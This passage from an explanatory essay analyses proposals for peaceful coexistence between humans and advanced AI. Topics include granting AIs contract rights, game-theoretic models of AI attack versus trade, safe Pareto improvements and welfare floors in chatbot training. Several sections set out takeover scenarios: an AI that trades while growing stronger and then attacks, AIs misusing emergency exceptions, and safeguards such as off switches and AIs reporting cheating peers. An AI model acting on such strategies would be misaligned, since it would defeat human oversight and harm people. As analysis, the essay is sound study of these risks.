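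A contract in which both sides promise never to attack wouldn't work either, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AIs make ordinary small contracts that courts can enforce, such as trading a vaccine for computing time. AIs would also need to be able to own property, because otherwise anyone could take their earnings. And they would need to be able to sue people who damage them. In the model, each contract gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 contracts each side has 5,001, which is more than it could have gained by attacking.

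Peace isn't the only stable result, though, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. If one side expects an attack, it still does better to attack too. Suppose trade is worth V to each side in the long run. Trading is the better choice for an AI only if it thinks the chance that people will keep the peace is above

1,000 / (V − 4,000).

If V is 5,100, the AI has to be about 91% sure, but if V is 10,000, it only has to be 17% sure. This is why Salib and Goldstein want to grant the rights early. People could exploit weak AIs, so paying them instead is a costly way for people to show they mean to cooperate.

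Evidence from human conflicts partly supports the argument. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these cases needed many of the same things and had no prospect of making each other obsolete.

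The model leaves out two things that matter a great deal for very capable AIs. The first is the chance that trade will end. If each contract has a 0.1% chance of being the last, the expected total from trade is 3,000, and attacking at once yields more. Salib and Goldstein write that allowing for this kind of discounting would generally just increase the number of contracts needed, but in this case no number is enough. The second is what victorious AIs could produce after a war with the land and machines they had captured. If they could make 2 per round, trade would take 5,000 rounds to catch up with attacking, and if they could make 3, it never would.

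Trade may also give an AI a reason to postpone an attack rather than abandon it. The AI could spend years earning money and growing stronger, then attack when it no longer needed anyone. Salib and Goldstein consider this the main way their proposal could make things worse. They would deny AIs any right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private, and would forbid them to buy weapons or political influence. Fines can deter an AI with property to lose, but an AI that expects deletion anyway has no reason to obey. Salib and Goldstein also suggest that people keep ways to make war less attractive to AIs, such as an imperfect off switch or a system that would cripple advanced chip production if AIs took over.

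The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar view in a comment on Barnett's 2024 essay about alignment through trade. He thought that paying AIs could make a good outcome considerably more likely, as long as safeguards gave the company some bargaining power. For example, the company might have a good chance of catching an AI that cheated, or it might use several AIs so that one honest AI could report the others and explain what they were doing.

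The most realistic deal with AIs that have other goals is probably one in which the AI gets something it wants and takes a serious risk if it cheats. But the safeguards have to come first, and they have to keep working as AIs improve. Salib and Goldstein accept that granting or withholding rights would make no difference if AIs could defeat people without losing anything and had no use for them.

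### Would AIs keep one another in check?

People may not have to restrain the strongest AIs by themselves if small players gain by upholding the rules, as Miller, Peterson and Duettmann argue. In the Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, they add that the rules let each AI use the others' skills. They quote Drexler, who suggested in 1988 that AI systems could control each other as institutions do. They also quote OpenAI's Sam Altman, who thought that many AIs would work together to stop the occasional bad one.

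*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) adds a reason for AIs to restrain each other's growth. An AI that builds a stronger AI faces the same danger as people who build one. If a paperclip-making AI creates a more powerful system to collect steel, the new system may dismantle its creator for the metal. Giving the new system the creator's own goal doesn't necessarily help, because if each is rewarded only for the paperclips it makes itself, they become rivals. Salib thinks AIs might therefore agree not to improve until they know how to do it safely.

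But AIs could keep the peace among themselves and still take people's land. European powers signed treaties about territory on other continents, often without asking the people who lived there. Barnett gave several reasons to expect AIs to include people in the rules. They would inherit human laws and customs and want a predictable legal system. Each AI would also become obsolete one day, so it wouldn't want to live in a society that robs the obsolete. He pointed out that younger people don't band together to rob the retired, and that large countries usually leave small ones alone.

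A commenter objected that an AI's own theft would hardly affect how others treated it later, so it might as well steal before they did. Barnett replied that the law would deal with individual thieves, and that robbing a whole group takes a collective decision. That answers the objection, but AIs could collectively decide to protect old AIs and not people. Another commenter noted that dogs and cats have done fairly well among humans, but only by adapting to what humans want.

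A more basic doubt is whether there will be many separate AIs. People need markets partly because nobody can copy a surgeon's skill into a lawyer's head. If AIs can copy skills between them, a single system might learn everything, and its parts would have no need to trade. Others reply that AIs working on different jobs may remain distinct, because each job requires specific information and an AI can attend to only so much at once. How much AIs can share will depend on techniques for continual learning that researchers are still developing.

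AIs that merged into one could still trade with people, because even a single AI has a limited number of chips and might gain by hiring someone to look after them. The greater loss would be that AIs no longer check one another. If a million copies share one goal and coordinate perfectly, they effectively act as one, and none of them has a reason to defend Ana's plot against the rest.

### What makes refusal safe

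Friedman's island households could safely turn down any trade because each could go back to producing for itself. For Ana to be as free to refuse an AI's offer, she needs enough to live on without selling it anything, and the AI must be unable or unwilling to punish her or take what she has. It matters much less whether she has a comparative advantage in anything if both conditions hold. Without either one, she may have no real choice, even if the AI calls the result a deal.

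The form of her income matters too. A pension of 3 A stops being enough if AIs bid the price of the land and energy she needs up to 6 A. A plot with its own energy supply would still keep her alive, whatever AIs would pay for it, as long as someone protects it. Governments do this today, though they may become less willing if they no longer depend on people's work and taxes. Courts can protect her only if they can enforce their judgments against the most capable AIs.

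Contracts can't create this protection, because they depend on it. It has to come from people's own power, from AIs that restrain each other on people's behalf, or from AIs that care what happens to people. An AI might not have to care very much to leave people the energy they need to live. Yudkowsky calculates that eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. But if an AI spared this energy only because it cared, people would be relying on its values for protection, which supporters of voluntary exchange hoped to avoid.

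## Can the standard be repaired?

If people's safety depends partly on what AIs care about, somebody has to choose those values. Several groups of researchers hope to limit that choice by keeping part of the Pareto standard and adding what it lacks. Each addition fixes a failure of the standard but also introduces a value judgement that supporters of the original proposal hoped to avoid.

### Safe Pareto improvements

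To know whether a change is a Pareto improvement, people have to know what would have happened without it, and with advanced AI they often can't. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for what they call safe Pareto improvements, changes that leave everyone at least as well off no matter what would have happened otherwise.

In their main example, two countries called Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each can send its army to demand the desert, or refrain and use the army only to defend its own territory. Aliceland's payoff comes first:

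| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts, and even excellent experts may lead the countries into war. A country could also raise no army and send only its leader to demand the desert. If both did this, their rival demands wouldn't cause a war, and each would get 1. But neither country will disarm alone, because a country without an army gets −5 if the other has one.

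The parliaments can solve this by giving their commissions new instructions. Each tells its commission to raise no army and to choose only between sending the leader and making no demand. Each also tells its commission to treat two rival demands as being as bad as war. To bring this about, a parliament might cut the experts' pay after rival demands by as much as it would have after a war. Each parliament's instructions apply only if the other gives the same ones.

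The commissions now face the same numbers as in the table, so Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions will make the same choices. Whenever the countries would have gone to war, the two leaders make rival demands instead, and each country gets 1 rather than −3. In every other case both countries get what they would have got. Without the pretended penalty, both commissions would always demand the desert, and a country that would have won it outright would get 1 instead of 2.

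The instructions help both countries whenever the chance of war is above zero, so nobody has to estimate that chance. For example, if each commission would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, war would have broken out one time in 16, and the instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

The method prevents the losses that come from failed bargaining, but it accepts whatever each side would have got by default, including what it would have got by force. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's games, one side may win 4 and leave the other with 0, while a compromise would give both 3. If each side has a 50% chance of getting 4 and a 50% chance of getting 0, each can expect only 2 on average, so both would prefer the compromise in advance. The compromise still isn't a safe Pareto improvement, because whoever would have won gets 3 instead of 4. The table also has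 no payoffs for the people who live in the desert, which Oesterheld and Conitzer describe as sparsely populated.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) found that safe improvements were much more common in random two-player games when the players could also pay each other. The result comes from 50,000 generated games of each size, from three to nine actions per player.

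They also found a way for rivals to gain by selling a ticket to an outsider. Suppose two rivals lose 9 each if both stand firm, and share a total of 6 in every other case. The rivals agree to always do something worth 6 in total, but to pay 24 to the ticket holder whenever both would have stood firm. They still lose 9 each in that case, so they have as much reason as before to back down. They sell the ticket beforehand and split the price. A buyer who thinks there is a 1 in 36 chance of receiving the 24 would pay up to 24/36, or about 0.67, which the rivals keep whatever happens.

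### A guarantee for AI agents

Two sides may want different safe improvements. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton consider replacing a war over territory with a lottery. One side might accept only a lottery that matches its chance of winning the war, while the other might accept only one with even odds. If neither gives way, they still face the war.

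DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, solve part of this problem for computer programs that can read each other's code. In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their users. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first user and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both users get 0. Their programs work as follows:

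1. Each program has a default way of bargaining, and both programs calculate where the two defaults would lead.
2. If both users could do better than that, each program lists other outcomes it would accept. The list can depend on the other program's code.
3. If the lists overlap, the programs pick an outcome from the overlap that they can't both improve on within it. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

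Each program can safely add slot 3 to its list. The other user gets only 1 from that slot, which is no more than she would get by giving in and accepting the slot she likes less, so her program gains nothing by bargaining harder to end up there. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each side is willing to use such a program, and that each then gets at least as much as in its least preferred efficient outcome, which here is 1 rather than 0.

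The guarantee is valuable when conflict would be worse than surrender. Macé and colleagues point out that if two nuclear powers would both rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, the guarantee rules out annihilation. It does much less in ordinary bargaining. If the company's agent insists on $9 out of $10 and Clara's insists on $4, she is still guaranteed only $0, the same as if the deal fails, because a split that gives her nothing is also efficient.

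The assumptions are demanding too. The agents must commit independently, be able to verify each other's commitments, and know all the payoffs, although Macé and colleagues expect that they can relax this last condition. Each agent must also believe that offering a fallback won't make the other bargain more aggressively. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies a weaker kind of commitment, which others can check only afterwards.

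DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé did this work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which now has a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements between powerful AIs. The Center worries that two AIs might each, before learning what the other has done, bind a successor to demand 60% of something. One of its remedies is a "surrogate goal". Suppose a blackmailer threatens a hospital that an AI protects. The AI's designers could make it care slightly more about a worthless statue than about the hospital, and give in to threats against the statue just as readily. The blackmailer then does better to threaten the statue, and if he carries out the threat, no patient suffers.

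He also gets as much money as before. The Center considers it an advantage that such methods preserve bargaining power, since a side that expected to lose power wouldn't take part. That is a good reason when the aim is to prevent a catastrophe. But preserving bargaining power also lets Cederborg's fanatic, who gains influence by wanting to hurt people, keep that influence even if he never hurts anyone.

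Making conflict less harmful may also tempt agents to demand more, and the Center is still working out which conditions would prevent this. Much of its agenda is about not ruling out safe improvements by accident. For example, a company might forbid its AI to change its goals without human approval, which would stop it from adopting a surrogate goal when no human is left to ask. The Center suggests an exception for such emergencies, but an AI with bad goals could claim that the exception applied. The Center also plans to test whether today's models make commitments that rule out safe improvements, and says that the models it has tried are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

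### A floor under each person's welfare

Safe improvements concern agents that bargain with each other, but a single chatbot can also help some people at others' expense. Companies usually train chatbots by asking many people which of two answers they prefer and pooling the results. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, training this way has the same average effect on people's welfare as running a separate random-dictator lottery for each question, in which one of those people is picked at random and the chatbot gives the answer that person would choose.

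They propose adding a limit on harm. Let U be how much a person gains from the model compared with a coin toss between the two available answers. The designer chooses the model that solves

maximise Σ w·U, subject to U ≥ b for every person,

where w is the person's weight and b is a floor that the designer sets. If b is 0, nobody may do worse than under the coin toss.

Suppose a model makes two kinds of decision that affect Ana and Clara. If it always takes Ana's side on the first kind, Ana gains 4 and Clara loses 2 compared with a coin toss. On the second kind they want the same thing, and each gains 1 when the model does it. With equal weights, the results are:

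| | Model takes Ana's side | Ana | Clara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 100% | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Clara may lose a tenth of her greatest possible gain | 82.5% | 3.6 | −0.3 | 3.3 |
| Nobody may lose | 75% | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The strictest floor works by giving Clara extra weight. If the designer counts her gains and losses twice, her loss of 2 balances Ana's gain of 4, so the first kind of decision is a tie, which the floor settles at 75%. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in general, a floor has the same effect as raising the weights of the people who would otherwise fall below it and leaving everyone else's weight unchanged.

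They calculated the effects for 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Some of them were worse off than under a coin toss whether the model maximised total welfare, learned from pooled answers in the usual way or followed a random dictator. A floor kept everyone at or above the chosen level. The average gain shrank as the floor became stricter, and protecting a small number of people accounted for most of the loss.

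This limit is more practical than a rule that no one may end up worse off than before AI, because a designer can estimate how people would fare if a coin toss chose the answer. But a coin toss is an odd baseline, because if both available answers insult Clara, the model can insult her every time without going below her floor. She may also do better than under a coin toss and still be worse off than before anyone built the model.

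A strict floor can also bring back the veto. If Ana and Clara were affected only by the first kind of decision, the coin toss would be the only policy that left neither below 0. The looser floor in the table avoids this by letting Clara lose a little, but someone has to decide how much she may lose.

Extra weight also goes to anyone who would fall below the floor, whatever the reason. If Clara loses 2 only because she hates to see Ana get her way, she gets the same protection, unless the designer has already excluded meddlesome preferences. She can also gain by exaggerating. If she claims she would lose 3 instead of 2, the model takes Ana's side only two thirds of the time, and Clara's true gain is a third of a point.

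A floor of 0 doesn't require comparing people's welfare, only knowing whether Clara prefers the model to a coin toss. Maximising the total does require such comparisons, which Robbins questioned. Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that a fixed list of features (15 in the chatbot data) captures what people care about, and that designers know roughly which questions the model will face. They leave open who should set the floors.

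### What people would agree to

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) propose negotiated standards for every kind of AI system, not only assistants. They call this approach contractualist, after the view in moral philosophy that rules are justified when people could agree to them on fair terms. A self-driving car would follow different rules from a personal assistant, and no system would have to add up everyone's preferences. Where people can't negotiate, an AI could follow the rules they would have agreed to.

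Fair agreement doesn't give everyone a veto. When the shareholders in the old treatment object to the cheap cure, a contractualist such as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a rule that allows its release. The shareholders would lose money under that rule, but patients would stay ill if the cure were blocked, so the patients have a much stronger objection to blocking it. The same test can protect a minority. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might get a veto even if most users would enjoy an AI that copies their stories. Clara could make a similar claim about her translations, though neither Pareto improvement nor voluntary exchange gives her that claim.

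But the shareholders in this example actually refused. When a designer follows a hypothetical agreement, someone other than the people affected decides whose refusal counts, and the right to refuse was one of the main attractions of voluntary exchange. Bob, who wants heretics punished, would call his objection to a merciful AI reasonable.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss two ways to judge whether an agreement is fair. One is to check whether everyone benefits compared with a fair starting position, as Gauthier did, but this again requires choosing a baseline. The other, which they prefer, is to require reasons that nobody could reasonably reject, but this requires a view of which reasons are good. They also accept that mutual benefit isn't always possible, and that people may have to agree on compensation for a harm instead.

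They argue that people will agree on rules more easily than on a scale for ranking every possible outcome. That is surely true of traffic rules, which people follow without agreeing on where anyone should drive. It is less clearly true of the decisions that matter most. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that people who disagree can often use separate AI systems, but that disagreement becomes dangerous when one group's system seriously harms others.

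An AI can't hold or simulate a fair negotiation before every decision, so *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes approximations for when time and computing power are limited. For example, an assistant might apply a standard rule to a routine request and work through everyone's objections only when a lot is at stake. The designer then has to judge which cases are routine, and people with unusual needs are the most likely to be harmed by a mistake.

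*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that aligning AI systems isn't enough if the institutions around them pursue the wrong goals. For example, a user wants friendship, the social network measures daily users, and its investors look at quarterly revenue. Each step loses information about what the user wanted. The paper proposes aligning AI and institutions together, using "thick models of value", which record why people want something as well as what they choose. A list of preferences looks the same whether someone puts career before family out of ambition or because of pressure.

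This would help with Ben's AI companion, because a system that knew he had subscribed for company on lonely evenings could recognise that losing his friends was a failure. Edelman and colleagues say that their approach doesn't impose any single vision of a good life. But it needs a way to tell values such as love and responsibility from fads and addictions, and for this they would rely on what most people recognise as a value. A hermit or a member of a small religious order might reasonably worry about that test. Edelman and colleagues also describe the approach as mostly theoretical so far, with few working examples.

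### One condition among several

A designer could use the Pareto standard only to rule out waste. The AI should not choose an outcome if everyone affected would prefer another available one. Under this condition, the AI may still make changes that leave some people worse off. Releasing the cure and withholding it both satisfy the condition, so the designer needs another principle to choose between them.

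Used this way, the standard gives nobody a veto, but it also doesn't protect people from loss, as Ben's theft of Ana's bicycle showed. People therefore need rights, such as a right not to be robbed or threatened. Rights can conflict even with this modest standard, as Lewd's and Prude's did, so a designer has to decide whether the rights or the standard takes priority. The designer also has to discount agreement that rests on false beliefs, or the AI would treat a bet that Ana and Ben didn't make as waste.

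That leaves the question of how to divide a gain. Nash's rule, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, is one answer. In 1975, the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another. Their rule starts from the most that each side could gain from a deal if the other gained nothing. It gives both sides the same fraction of that maximum, and makes the fraction as large as possible.

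Take the surplus of 100 from Clara's checking job, and suppose that neither she nor the company has another option unless the table says otherwise:

| Situation | Clara's part under Nash | Clara's part under Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Both value every unit equally | 50 | 50 |
| The first units matter most to Clara (her utility is the square root of her part) | 33 | 38 |
| A pay scale prevents her from getting more than 60 | 50 | 37.5 |
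| The company can make her 40 worse off if she refuses | 30 | 30 |

In the third row, the pay scale doesn't change the result under Nash's rule, because Clara is still allowed to gain 50. It does change the result under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, because Clara could now gain at most 60 while the company could still gain 100. Each gets 62.5% of its maximum, which is 37.5 for Clara and 62.5 for the company. Someone who thinks fairness depends on what each side could have hoped for will find this reasonable, but someone who thinks Clara shouldn't get less because of a limit nobody would have reached will prefer Nash's rule. The Pareto standard can't settle the disagreement, because both divisions satisfy it.

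In the last row, the company gains as much from its threat under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule as under Nash's. A right not to be threatened would raise Clara's share from 30 to 50 under either rule. Switching rules changes her share by less than 20 in every row.
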